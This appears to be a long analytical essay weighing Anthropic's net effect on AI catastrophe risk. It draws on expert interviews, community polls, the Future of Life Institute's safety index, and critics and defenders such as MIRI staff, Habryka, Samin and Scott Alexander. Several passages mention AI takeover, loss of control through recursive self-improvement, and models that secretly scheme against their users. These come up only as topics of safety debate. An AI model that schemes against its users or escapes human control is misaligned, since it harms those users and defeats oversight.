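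The commenter who listed the six groups also suggested judging such a gathering by whether it includes each group's sharpest critics of the consensus. They named Yudkowsky and Habryka for the MIRI side and guessed the summit would get a middling score.

### Seventeen interviews

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports older interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean asked them what human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe and what could prevent one. He then asked whether the safety community had made any big mistakes or was making them now, which let people bring up the labs without being asked about them.

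Interviewees reached no consensus on the community's mistakes, but one of the seven most common themes was "supporting the leading AGI companies resulting in race dynamics". Others were that the community had been too insular, had relied too much on theoretical argument, and had ignored policy for too long. Some interviewees also considered the call for a pause in AI development a mistake.

So the complaint that safety-minded people had helped the labs to race was already familiar among experts before Anthropic released Claude 3. The interviews don't establish how many held it. McLean warned that when he reports a number of people holding a view, the rest did not necessarily disagree, since many topics never came up in a given conversation. Interviewees were also asked about mistakes, so anyone who thought that backing Anthropic had been one of the community's best decisions had no reason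 to mention it.

McLean approached several people at MIRI, but none were available. He considered this a serious gap, partly because many interviewees criticised MIRI and he had little chance to hear its side. Without MIRI staff, the interviewees were probably also friendlier to the labs, on average, than the field as a whole.

Four interviewees stressed recklessness or lack of care at AI companies when describing how humanity might go extinct, which suggests that a more careful developer could reduce the risk. But Adam Gleave called it "an open question" whether a reasonably careful company would be enough to prevent a takeover by AI. If it would not be, much of the argument for having Anthropic at the frontier depends on its influence over others.

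### Polls on alignment controversies

In June 2026 the research group CaML polled EA Forum readers to find out where the community disagrees about alignment (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*). Readers rated their agreement with seven statements, including ones on whether aligning AI to humans would prevent moral catastrophes for animals, and whether researchers undervalue giving AI specific values compared with keeping it under control. A second round followed a month later, with statements on AI suffering, benchmarks and evidence of misalignment. CaML first gave these statements to a panel of 15 alignment researchers, including Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, and promised a report comparing the panel's answers with the community's.

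The statements were about AI systems and research rather than companies, so even a full comparison would not show what either group thinks of Anthropic. The company came up only in passing. One voter in the first round dismissed its report on AI welfare as "humane-washing". In the second round, one voter thought Claude models were better aligned than OpenAI's GPT models, and another noted how much work had gone into making Claude care about animals.

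One statement somewhat relevant to the argument about racing was that a world with several competing powers would lose more than 90% of the value it could otherwise have kept. Paolo Bova, who leaned towards agreeing, pointed to models of technology races in which developers cut back on safety even when they would bear much of the damage themselves. If those models are right, it is not enough for a new competitor to have good intentions. Another voter, Ozzie Gooen, thought that reasonable parties could use capable AIs to negotiate.

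Vasco Grilo declined to answer the second round, saying his answers could range from strong agreement to strong disagreement depending on the definitions. CaML replied that more precise questions might put people off. Any poll of researchers about Anthropic's net impact will face the same trade-off, since a fair question has to describe the alternative world, and busy people may not read a question that long.

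### How the AI Safety Index works

Unlike these surveys, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes expert judgements of Anthropic by name. Seven reviewers graded nine companies for the fourth edition, published in July 2026. The panel included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and David Krueger, whom McLean had also interviewed. The institute gave them evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, gathered from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies.

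Reviewers graded each company by letter in the areas they knew, against an absolute standard, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each area, then averaged the six area scores.

| Area | Examples of what reviewers considered | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
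|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | Published rules for finding and limiting risks | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | Plans for controlling future AI, safety research | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | Company structure, protection of whistleblowers | B | C | C− |
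| Information sharing | Openness about models, voluntary codes, policy positions | B+ | B− | B− |
| **Overall** | | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

Anthropic has come first in every edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety assessment. It received a C in November 2024, when no other company did better than D+, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. It has received a C+ in each of the three editions since. In December 2025 every company received a D or an F for existential safety. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that the reviewers had found this "kind of jarring".

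Anthropic and OpenAI have the same grade in existential safety, the area closest to the safety community's main concern. Most of Anthropic's lead comes from governance, current harms and information sharing. All six areas have equal weight, so existential safety makes up a sixth of the total. If it made up half, Anthropic would still rank first, but its score would fall to about 2.05, roughly a C, based on converting the letter grades above to points.

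Some of the lead may also be due to openness. The reviewers relied heavily on what companies chose to publish, and the institute had to assume that official reports were true. One of the ten indicators for information sharing was simply whether a company completed the institute's questionnaire. Openness is valuable, but a company that publishes its safety work will look better than one that does equally good work in private. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the seven reviewers behind the C+ average sharply disagreed.

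### Ranked first and still harmful

None of the 37 indicators compares the actual world with one without the company. To see why this matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that two careless labs each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total of about 10%. (Adding the risks is a fair approximation while they are small.) A third lab opens with better practices and a 3% chance, so it would come first in any ranking. The total falls to 8% if the new lab drives one of the others out of the business, but rises to 13% if all three carry on.

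The newcomer could still do good by improving its rivals. If its example lowers the risk from each of them by *x* points, the total is

2(5 − *x*) + 3 = 13 − 2*x*,

which is below the original 10% only if *x* is more than 1.5. The newcomer's own grade would be the same in every case.

The reviewers' comments give some reason to doubt that Anthropic's influence has been so helpful lately. They judged its safety framework the most detailed in the industry, and it got the highest grade in that area. But the company had replaced a commitment to pause on its own with a promise to *consider* pausing, depending on what competitors do. One reviewer concluded that this change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their commitments too, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated this as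 the main news of the edition. The institute's first recommendation to Anthropic was to restore its commitment to pause on its own.

Several reviewers described both Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", in which AI makes better AI, and risking an irreversible loss of control. One called Anthropic's plan for this danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Krueger called the industry's lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

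The top-ranked company can also face serious accusations about harm today. The reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 children. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the system had been used, but that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. The accusation can be consistent with the top ranking, although Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, saw a contradiction. Anthropic's B− for current harms also reflects good results on safety benchmarks and its refusal to allow domestic surveillance, and an average can stay fairly high despite one very bad entry.

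A low grade is also a poor guide to net impact. The French company Mistral came last, with 0.33, partly because it had published no safety framework. If its models stay well behind the frontier, it may raise the risk of catastrophe less than any of the three top-graded companies.

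## Critics at MIRI, at Lightcone and among independent writers

Nobody at MIRI was available for McLean's interviews, but several people there have since published their opinions of Anthropic or of frontier labs in general. Oliver Habryka and others at Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, have done the same, as have some independent writers. All of them are critical. Some object mainly to the company's effect on the AI race, some to its honesty, and one to what its founders did at OpenAI before Anthropic existed.

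### What each critic has concluded

MIRI holds that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone does, and call for an aggressive policy response to prevent it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are among the six authors. MIRI's objection covers every frontier lab, so it would apply to Anthropic even if the company kept all its promises and had the best safety programme in the industry.

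Soares has also criticised Anthropic in particular. On 19 November 2026, the day of the company's share offering, he published *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* under his username (So8res, 2026). He argued that the company does not act sensibly even by its leaders' own view of the danger, and called its communications "slimy". But he had no confident answer to whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than your competitors.

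Rob Bensinger had put the chance that effective altruism's effect on existential risk from AI was positive at only about 55%. When someone asked what the bad parts were, he replied on X in 2026 that EA had been a major early source of money and talent for two leading AI companies that were "burning the commons". In a follow-up he wrote that Anthropic had "behaved absurdly irresponsibly" and "may or may not be slightly better than OpenAI". His 55% applies to the whole movement, with Anthropic counted among the negatives, and he gave no figure for Anthropic's own net impact.

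Habryka commented under the March 2024 poll that Anthropic had "caused a lot of harm". He was judging the company as a whole, and he cited both the arms race and the "really heavily distorting incentives" he said Anthropic put on much of the safety and governance field. His opinion had not softened by 2026. He thought it would have been "a much better world" if the 200 or more worried people who went to Anthropic, or into internal politics at OpenAI, had instead worked on treaties and public education.

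In 2025 Mikhail Samin, an independent writer, said that dozens of people do capabilities work at Anthropic because they believe it helps the world. "It is not net-positive," he told them, though he had no strong opinion about alignment jobs there. That November he published a long critique of the company's honesty and governance, which concluded that Anthropic was untrustworthy and much closer to an average frontier lab than its staff believed. He called its impact hugely negative, but only if the danger from AI is about as great as he thinks.

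Remmelt Ellen, another independent writer, argued in September 2025 that Anthropic's founders had acted as "moderate accelerationists" from the start. He warned that the post was not a balanced analysis, and told people who had joined later that it was probably not about their work.

A commenter under the 2024 poll expected Anthropic's strategy to be "net bad for humanity, given how the landscape currently looks". In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) listed several points in the strategy's defence before calling it "deeply flawed".

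These critics make four kinds of argument: Anthropic speeds up the race; it draws talent and makes frontier development look respectable; it weakens regulation; and its promises do not bind it. The table leaves out MIRI's general case, which doesn't depend on any of these arguments.

| Critic | Speeds up the race | Draws talent, lends respectability | Weakens regulation | Promises do not bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
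| Bensinger | Pursues self-improving AI | **Main:** EA's money and staff, reassuring messages | Dismisses a deal with China | Misled investors and the public |
| Soares | | **Main:** plays down the danger | Does too little to change the situation | Acts against its stated beliefs |
| Habryka | **Main** | **Main:** distorts the safety field | The term "responsible scaling" misleads | Secret agreements with staff |
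| Samin | Brings disaster closer | Misleads its own employees | **Main** | **Main** |
| Remmelt | **Main:** from GPT-2 onwards | "Safety-washing" | Prefers voluntary rules | Drifted from early commitments |
| 2024 commenter | **Main** | | | Unlikely to pause when it matters |
| CA23 | **Main:** races for a lead it won't have | | | |

### Speeding up the race

Anthropic's usual defence is that if somebody is going to build very powerful AI, a careful developer should be in front. The defence and the objection can be put into a single inequality. Let *w* be the chance that Anthropic gets to superintelligence first, and *d* the number of percentage points by which the risk is lower if it does than if another lab does. Let *a* be the points of risk that Anthropic adds by making everyone go faster. Leaving its other effects aside, Anthropic reduces the risk if

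*wd* > *a*.

With invented values of 40% for *w* and 5 points for *d*, the left side is 2 points. The company does more good than harm as long as its effect on the race does less than 2 points of damage.

People who agree with Bensinger and colleagues will set *d* close to zero, because a method that cannot control a superintelligence will fail even if a careful developer uses it. On that assumption, any acceleration makes Anthropic harmful, however much better it is than OpenAI. A supporter who thinks careful engineering could keep a superintelligence under control will choose a much larger *d*. I expect most arguments about Anthropic and the race to depend mainly on this number, but the critics seldom give one.

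The size of *a* depends on what would have happened without the company. In 2025 one LessWrong commenter guessed that advanced AI would arrive five to ten years later if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, because everyone else mostly follows them. The commenter's example was OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Many researchers had been toying with the same idea, but the rest of the industry invested heavily in it only after OpenAI had shown that it worked. That estimate assumes all three labs stop, however. Another commenter doubted that Anthropic's stopping alone would do much good, pointing out that they had given up capabilities research about ten years earlier and still couldn't tell whether it had made any difference.

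Remmelt starts his case for a large effect with events before Anthropic existed. Drawing on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, he says Dario Amodei pushed OpenAI to train GPT-3 on ten thousand advanced chips when other researchers considered a few dozen a lot. In January 2020 a group that included most of Anthropic's later founders published the "scaling laws" paper, which showed how a model's performance improves with more data, computing power and size. Remmelt thinks competitors learned from it where to invest. He rejects the reply that somebody else would soon have done the same, because Google's leaders did not commit fully until ChatGPT alarmed them in late 2022. He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles.

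If Remmelt is right, the charge against the founders is serious, but much of it doesn't count towards Anthropic's net impact. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so it would exist even if the founders had never started a company. Only what they did from 2021 onwards counts, and his evidence for that period is weaker. He lists Claude's long context window in 2023, its popularity with programmers in 2024 and an early agent that could operate a computer, but concedes that none was a major advance on the state of the art. Later models have made the charge easier to support than it was when he wrote.

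Paul Christiano, who worked with Amodei at OpenAI, defended the earlier scaling with an argument about "hardware overhang". If developers hold back while computer chips keep improving, someone can later scale up very suddenly, leaving society less time to adjust. Christiano thought this effect outweighed all the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed. Remmelt answers that buying chips encourages manufacturers to make more of them, so scaling that uses up the overhang also helps create more of it.

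A commenter replying to Samin offered a different defence, based on spending. They estimated that the world spends $0.1 billion on AI safety and $200 billion on capabilities. A company that raised these to $1 billion and $210 billion would increase safety spending tenfold and capabilities spending by 5%. The figures are rough, and they support Anthropic only if extra safety money buys useful progress. Another commenter thought it bought very little, arguing that 22 years of alignment research had produced nothing comparable to the breakthroughs behind modern AI and that humanity's best hope was for someone to stop capabilities research.

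CA23 has a more specific objection. In CA23's reading, Anthropic intends to race to the most capable AI it can still control, then pause and use its lead over competitors for alignment research. It would then continue to superintelligence and gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that would make the world secure. The plan depends on that lead, which CA23 expects to be less than a month. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) explains that he thinks a plan of this general kind is dangerous but hard to improve on if a global pause doesn't come in time.

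Some critics refuse to weigh the risks at all. In a 2025 LessWrong exchange, one of them compared building superintelligence to murder. If several people plan to kill Bob, the critic argued, you may not try to kill him yourself just because your attempt is a little less likely to succeed. The other party preferred the comparison with a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient. Which comparison fits better depends partly on whether the patient is dying, that is, whether superintelligence is coming anyway. But surgeons also ask for consent, an issue the 2024 commenter raised separately. That commenter expected most people to be furious if they understood the risks Anthropic thought it might be taking on their behalf.

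### Drawing talent and lending respectability

Habryka estimates that about 55% of the safety talent in effective altruism, weighted by his view of people's ability, works at Anthropic. He had kept spreadsheets over the years and checked the figure with others. Someone in the same discussion doubted it, especially if it included people in non-technical work, and nobody can check the weights. Even a much lower share would mean that Anthropic employs a large part of a small field.

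Habryka is partly concerned about what Anthropic's safety staff would otherwise be doing, such as drafting treaties or briefing members of Congress. He also thinks that employees tend to defer to their employer, so a field employed largely by Anthropic will come to share its assumptions. The LessWrong team member who gave every lab a negative score in 2025 had a similar worry. Neither denies that the company does some good research. Their objection would be weaker if most of its safety staff could not have done comparable work elsewhere, which is what Anthropic's founders argued when they said safety research needs frontier models.

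Bensinger's version is about what the public hears. He usually doubts that people who worsened the race made much difference, because others might have taken their place. He made an exception for effective altruists, because he thought ordinary scientists in their position would have been more inclined to say plainly that they were frightened. He attributed three attitudes to "Dario and a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people":

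- They worry only about dangers that current data already show.
- They assume that alignment is manageable until someone proves otherwise, but that international agreement is impossible until someone proves otherwise.
- They play down their fears in order to gain influence.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, replied that Bensinger was badly misdescribing other people's views and "should be ashamed". Shlegeris knew the people who had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, including Carlsmith, and said they had spent years thinking about dangers that did not yet exist. He had never felt pressure from them to hide his concerns. Bensinger apologised for blurring groups together and for mixing sarcasm into his summaries.

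The reply defended Anthropic much less. Shlegeris called the first attitude a reasonable, if simplified, statement of the position of Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan, and thought it "somewhat reasonable" to accuse the company of the second. He rejected the third because Anthropic's leaders don't see themselves as coordinating with the safety community. Habryka thought Bensinger's description was partly a straw man but reasonably accurate for the company's leadership.

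They disagreed more about honesty. Bensinger accepts that Amodei has given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", but says he did so only when an interviewer asked, and in words that mean little to outsiders. Bensinger would judge Anthropic by its average public statement, giving more weight to the ones it promotes most. Soares cites an exchange from September 2026, when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

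Shlegeris offers another explanation for such answers. He believes Amodei sincerely puts the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5%, with the larger figure presumably covering other disasters too. Shlegeris considers the lower estimate very bad, but a person who holds it can sound calm without deceiving anyone. If Shlegeris is right, Amodei isn't hiding fears about misalignment, though he has still failed to tell the public clearly about a one in four chance of disaster from all causes. Sincere disbelief may also worry critics more than dishonesty would, since a leader who doesn't believe in a danger has little reason to prepare for it.

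### Weakening regulation

Samin's longest complaint is about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and follow them. Amodei had told the US Senate in 2023 that the law should require testing and auditing. When the bill came up, Anthropic opposed creating a state agency to set standards and penalizing bad safety practices before any harm had occurred. It argued that the field was too young to have established best practices for the law to enforce.

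By Samin's count, the legislature fully met five of Anthropic's requests, partly met three and refused one. Amodei then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Anthropic never formally supported it. The governor vetoed the bill.

 Samin thinks the company wanted to tell its staff that it backed the bill and its investor Amazon that it didn't.

Samin's own account answers much of his criticism. He says that other AI companies behaved much worse, and that the letter did more good than silence would have because it undermined claims that the bill would ruin the industry. Remmelt reports that the bill's supporters saw the letter as one of the most significant positive developments at the time. Samin compares Anthropic with "some idealized version of Anthropic that truly cared about AI safety". That is a fair way to judge the company's sincerity, but judging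 its net impact requires a comparison with a world without Anthropic, where the remaining labs might simply have fought the bill.

One of Samin's claims does bear on that comparison. He says Anthropic's early opposition made some EA-aligned organisations less willing to spend resources supporting the bill. A hostile company with no standing in the safety community could not have had this effect. If the effect was large, Anthropic may have hurt the bill's chances more than OpenAI did, even though Anthropic's final position was friendlier.

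In 2025, Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who leads its policy work, warned that the fines in New York's RAISE Act posed a real risk to smaller companies. The bill's sponsor called his comments misleading, and Samin called them a lie. The bill applied only to developers that spend more than $100 million on computing power to train a model. It is hard to see which small companies could have met that threshold, though Clark may have read the bill differently.

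Citing unnamed sources, Samin also reports that Anthropic's representatives privately argued against mandatory safety policies in Europe, and that Clark lobbied a congressman in December 2024 for a federal law to override state rules. Readers cannot check these claims. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, a significant step for the head of a leading lab, but he wanted state laws to be "narrowly focused on transparency". Remmelt points out that this would exclude anything as demanding as SB 1047.

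An older objection is that voluntary rules replace binding ones. When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, Habryka disliked the name because it implied that a lab clearly *can* scale responsibly and should continue by default. Christiano, by then a trustee of Anthropic, defended such policies because he thought they made effective regulation more likely, and said he would have significant reservations if he thought they made it less likely. He also said they were no substitute for regulation and a well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk further. Since his defence relied on a prediction about what governments would do, the later lobbying counts against it to the extent that Samin and Remmelt describe that lobbying correctly.

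Bensinger accuses Amodei of being the first and loudest head of an AI company to call for racing China, and of dismissing an agreement that his talk of racing makes harder to reach. Amodei has said he would like another five to ten years before AGI but that a deal with China would be very hard to enforce. In autumn 2026, after Bensinger's post, he called for the whole industry to slow down, which partly answers the criticism. The call didn't satisfy Soares, who thinks anyone who takes on building superintelligence must do everything in their power to "change the circumstances".

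### Promises that do not bind

The oldest accusation of bad faith is that Anthropic misled people about whether it would advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the first investors, came away from talks with Amodei believing that Anthropic had a policy of not doing so. The writer Gwern, who spoke to Amodei in October 2022, understood that the company would build leading models for research but release only second-best ones. Samin adds that Nishad Singh had the same impression as Moskovitz. Singh was an executive at FTX, another early investor. In March 2024, Anthropic presented Claude 3 as a model that pushed the boundaries of AI capabilities.

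Some employees later told a LessWrong writer that this had been a general aim at the time and never a commitment. The writer listed possible explanations, from listeners reading too much into Amodei's words to Amodei lying to them, and argued that even an honest misunderstanding was bad when Amodei was raising large sums to build something dangerous. A simple mishearing is less likely because three people had the same impression, although they could all have heard the same ambiguous phrase.

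One former MIRI researcher thought that Anthropic's leadership had been either dishonest or negligent about its intentions, but that it was probably good that Anthropic had pushed the frontier. On that view, the broken promise damaged trust, but a critic who wants to show net harm also needs the argument about the race.

The evidence on secret agreements is firmer. Habryka revealed in mid-2024 that Anthropic had asked some departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or to mention the promise. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said the company was removing such terms and regretted that some agreements had been unclear. Habryka called the part about unclear wording "a straightforward lie". Neel Nanda, a former employee, confirmed that his own agreement had explicitly forbidden him to discuss it, and said Anthropic had since released him from it. This matters for any count of opinions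 because, for a time, some of the people who knew the company best could not criticise it.

Samin drew a general conclusion from these cases and from changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. If Anthropic's leaders were really learning, he argued, their changes of mind would resemble a random walk, with some towards more caution and some towards less. He saw them going in one direction. Suppose there were five changes and each was equally likely to go either way. The chance that all five would loosen the rules is

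(1/2)⁵ = 1/32,

or about 3%. That looks damning, but it assumes that the changes were independent and that Samin did not choose them for their direction. A single discovery, for instance that competitors were moving faster than expected, could justify loosening several rules at once. Samin was also collecting examples of backsliding, so a tightened rule would have been less likely to make his list. The pattern is still some evidence for his suspicion, just much less than the 3% suggests.

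The 2024 commenter was more worried about Anthropic's promise to stop if its models became dangerous, which it had not yet had to keep. The commenter thought the company might well pause after an obvious warning, but expected most warnings to be ambiguous. Some invented numbers show why that matters. Suppose Anthropic would lose 10 units by pausing and 100 in a catastrophe, while humanity as a whole would lose 10,000 in the catastrophe. A company that considered only its own losses would pause when the chance of catastrophe was above 10%, although pausing would be better for humanity at any chance above 0.1%. The company therefore has a reason to explain away warnings when the chance is between 0.1% and 10%.

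One commenter objected to Samin that the people who run Anthropic must care about survival, because they would die in the catastrophe too and so lose far more than the company would. The 2024 commenter had already accepted that many of them do care, but thought that money, status and influence on this scale distort people's judgement of whether a danger is real.

### If alignment proved easy

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company is great if the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if they are much harder than that. Several of the critics would agree that their verdict depends on how hard the problems are, including whether existing techniques are enough to keep even a superintelligence under control.

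If the risk from misalignment were small, the argument about the race would be much weaker. CA23 grants that Anthropic's strategy might be optimal if that risk is negligible, and the 2024 commenter thought it might make sense if safety could roughly keep pace with capabilities. The extinction argument of Bensinger and colleagues would fail, since it depends on the assumption that a superintelligence would very probably have the wrong goals. Samin's claim of a hugely negative impact would no longer apply, because its stated condition would not be met. Some reasons to dislike a race would remain, because faster progress also leaves less time to prepare for AI-assisted weapons or for a small group that uses AI to seize power.

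Habryka's argument about talent would matter less too, because the field would have less need of the people Anthropic hired. His complaint that the company distorts other people's judgement would still hold, but the distortion would have done less damage. Part of the case against Anthropic's lobbying would also hold, because laws on testing and auditing can deal with misuse as well, and well-aligned AI will still do harm if it obeys a harmful owner. Remmelt's objections to military contracts don't depend on alignment.

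The accusations about honesty, such as that Amodei misled Moskovitz or that Clark misdescribed a bill, barely depend on how hard it is to control a superintelligence. They could all be true even if Anthropic had, on balance, made the world safer. Bensinger said his criticism was compatible with Anthropic having a chance of solving alignment.

The critic who compared the race to murder would probably hold the same view even if the race ended well. The critic objected to knowingly taking a large risk with everyone's lives, and a driver who speeds through a crowded street has done wrong even if nobody gets hurt. The argument would fail only if Anthropic had good grounds at the time for thinking the risk was small.

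## Supporters outside the company, and the undecided

Scott Alexander replied at length on X to Bensinger's criticism of effective altruism and Anthropic. He asked what the world would look like if the critics had got their way, and concluded that it would be worse. Other people who don't work at Anthropic have also sided with the company, usually with less conviction, and several have thought hard about its net impact and remain undecided. They often agree with the critics about the company's conduct, but disagree with them mainly about who would be building AI if Anthropic were not.

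### Alexander's world without Anthropic

Alexander wrote in 2026 that if the critics had prevailed, nobody would have founded Anthropic and nobody worried about safety would have joined any AI lab. The race would now be between OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI, with no alignment teams "beyond the don't-say-bad-words level". No head of a leading lab would be begging policymakers to take the danger seriously. Jan Leike, who does alignment research at Anthropic, would not have a substantial fraction of the world's computing power for that work.

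Alexander thought the world would have gained a couple of years in exchange, which he called pointless. He thought the time that matters is between people recognizing the danger and the danger arriving, and that slower progress would have delayed both equally.

That is a strong assumption. Say that slower progress delays the danger by *T* years, and that a share *k* of society's preparation has to wait for powerful AI to appear. The extra time for preparation is then

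(1 − *k*)*T*.

Alexander needs *k* to be close to 1. If it is 0.5, a two-year delay is worth one year of preparation.

Habryka thinks the work he wants on treaties and briefings should have started long ago, without waiting for stronger models. Someone who briefs European policymakers gave this view some indirect support. They estimated that about 88% of the policymakers they deal with had never had a conversation about the danger, and said the main shortage was of people to start one. These are one person's impressions, but they suggest that impressive AI models alone are not enough to alert governments to the danger.

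Alexander's comparison also removes much more than just Anthropic. It takes every safety-minded employee out of OpenAI and leaves out Google DeepMind, which is older than Anthropic and has its own safety team. If only Anthropic were missing, some of those people would presumably still work at the labs, so the world would look less bleak than the one he described.

Others in the discussion doubted the benefits Alexander listed. He had counted Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, as someone with $50 billion for a secret alignment project. One commenter replied that the company had never published anything about how it would make progress on alignment. Alexander admitted he had "no useful knowledge here", but he still found Sutskever's record encouraging. The example has little to do with Anthropic's net impact, since Sutskever left OpenAI to start a different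 company.

A more damaging objection came from a commenter who was fairly optimistic about solving alignment but thought that almost all work in the field was bad, and that much of it mainly advanced capabilities. The example was WebGPT, an OpenAI system that many alignment researchers had worked on and that the commenter called the precursor to ChatGPT. The commenter expected Sutskever, and probably Leike, to make similar mistakes. If that is right, some of what Alexander credits to Anthropic as safety work should count against the company instead.

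Another commenter argued that even successful safety research can do harm. Companies and governments may hold back an AI system because of a problem they can see. If researchers solve the visible problems but not the hidden ones, the system goes out sooner and the hidden problems cause harm. Someone replied that companies rarely delay a release over an unsolved problem. They would probably deploy models that secretly scheme against their users, for example, unless they had clear evidence of the scheming, so a method that prevents it would be very valuable. The reply fits the critics' view that the labs are unwilling to stop. If it is correct, Anthropic's research looks better, because it helps fix systems that would be released anyway.

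In reply to Shlegeris, who had criticised both him and Bensinger, Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI was trying to undermine everyone else's strategies. He also basically agreed that Dario Amodei's doubts about an AI takeover are indefensible, though he thought Amodei saw a high risk of something like a permanent dictatorship. He described Amodei as somewhere between a friend, "an ally-of-convenience" and a negotiating partner, and said that having such a person in charge of a frontier lab was "better than I expected". He did not withdraw his description of the world without Anthropic.

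People in the discussion also guessed how many others agree with Alexander. Habryka, who was so angry about Alexander's reply that he considered giving up his work, expected about 75% of people with an opinion on the matter to side with Alexander. He thought the reply would do well on the EA Forum and at the Summit on Existential Security. Shlegeris doubted that the leaders of EA organisations would approve of it. A third person thought both posts were about equally wrong, and that Alexander's would please EA-aligned safety people while Bensinger's would please those who expect doom.

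Habryka's guess is some evidence because it goes against his own side. But he was predicting how readers would receive a long attack on MIRI that also defended Anthropic. He expected them to cheer the attack and dismiss parts of the rest, so 75% would be too high an estimate of the share who think Anthropic is net positive.

### An investor and a refusal

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, discussed his decision in 2025 in the comments on Remmelt's essay. People often ask him why he invests in AI if it worries him. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and he said any better policy had to account for three facts. Prominent AI founders raise money easily, so in most alternative worlds venture capitalists would have backed Anthropic from the start. He gives away more when he is richer. The world needs his donations more if AI progresses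 quickly, which is also when AI shares are likely to do well.

Tallinn was sure that the founders could have raised as much without him and Moskovitz, perhaps at a better valuation. He believed they had simply not wanted a venture capitalist's interest in profit to play a big part in their early strategy. He added that having "aligned" investors to point to had plausibly helped with early recruitment, but he wasn't sure. If he is right, money from safety-minded investors affected what kind of company Anthropic became more than whether it existed.

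Wei Dai, a LessWrong writer known for work on decision theory, declined an opportunity to invest in Anthropic. He mainly wanted to avoid signalling approval of its plans and its views on safety, and to stay out of activities he thought would increase existential risk. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

Tallinn agreed about the signal. It had made him hesitate at the time, and he had discussed it with Soares and Yudkowsky. But when he tried to imagine a world in which he had declined, it did not seem "obviously better" to him, though he acknowledged that a difference might still become apparent.

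This is a weak claim, and it concerns Tallinn's investment rather than Anthropic. Someone could think that the company has done great harm and would have done the same harm with other people's money. When asked whether the safety efforts he had paid for made up for the faster development, Tallinn agreed that this was a question and said that not knowing whether something does good or harm "sucks". He said the question comes up repeatedly when his grant-making fund debates what to support. He belongs more with the undecided than with the supporters.

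Tallinn also conceded a point to his critics based on functional decision theory, which says people should choose as if they were choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. One investor's refusal would have changed little, but a refusal by every safety-minded investor might have changed more, at least for recruitment. Tallinn cited Dai's refusal as an example of this reasoning, but Dai promptly denied having reasoned this way. Dai suspects that people's values, risk tolerance and intuitions about AI differ so much that hardly any of their decisions are linked in the way the theory requires. He had relied on more ordinary ideas about ethics and strategy.

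Tallinn's defence depends almost completely on whether another investor would have stepped in, but Dai's refusal doesn't, because a person can decline to take part in something harmful even if it will go ahead anyway.

### Good despite its conduct

In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin asked for help with a website making his case against capabilities work at Anthropic. One commenter advised him to engage much more seriously with people who think the company is net positive. The commenter reported often meeting people who accept a good part of Samin's criticism, including that Anthropic's leaders appease safety-minded employees in misleading ways, but who still believe that the company is strongly net positive and that capabilities work there is among the best things anyone can do. According to the commenter, these people typically assume that moderately more effort on the kinds of safety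 measures companies already use would reduce the risk substantially.

The commenter was less enthusiastic, and thought capabilities work at Anthropic was "probably somewhat net positive". They were not very confident and could imagine changing their mind. They added that most altruistic people with similar views should probably do something else, unless they were exceptionally well suited to capabilities work compared with safety research and other useful jobs. Another person in the discussion agreed that Anthropic had a bad record on its commitments and policy, but considered its capabilities work net positive. They thought the company had "way more capacity and propensity to do safety stuff" than other frontier labs.

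A commenter called Ryan, apparently the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, gave similar advice to an Anthropic employee. He guessed that the employee's capabilities work was good for the world because the benefit of making Anthropic more successful outweighed the harm of helping other AI developers. But he thought it was probably not the best thing the employee could do in the long run. He would recommend such a job only to altruists who are unusually suited to it, perhaps the top 10% or 20%.

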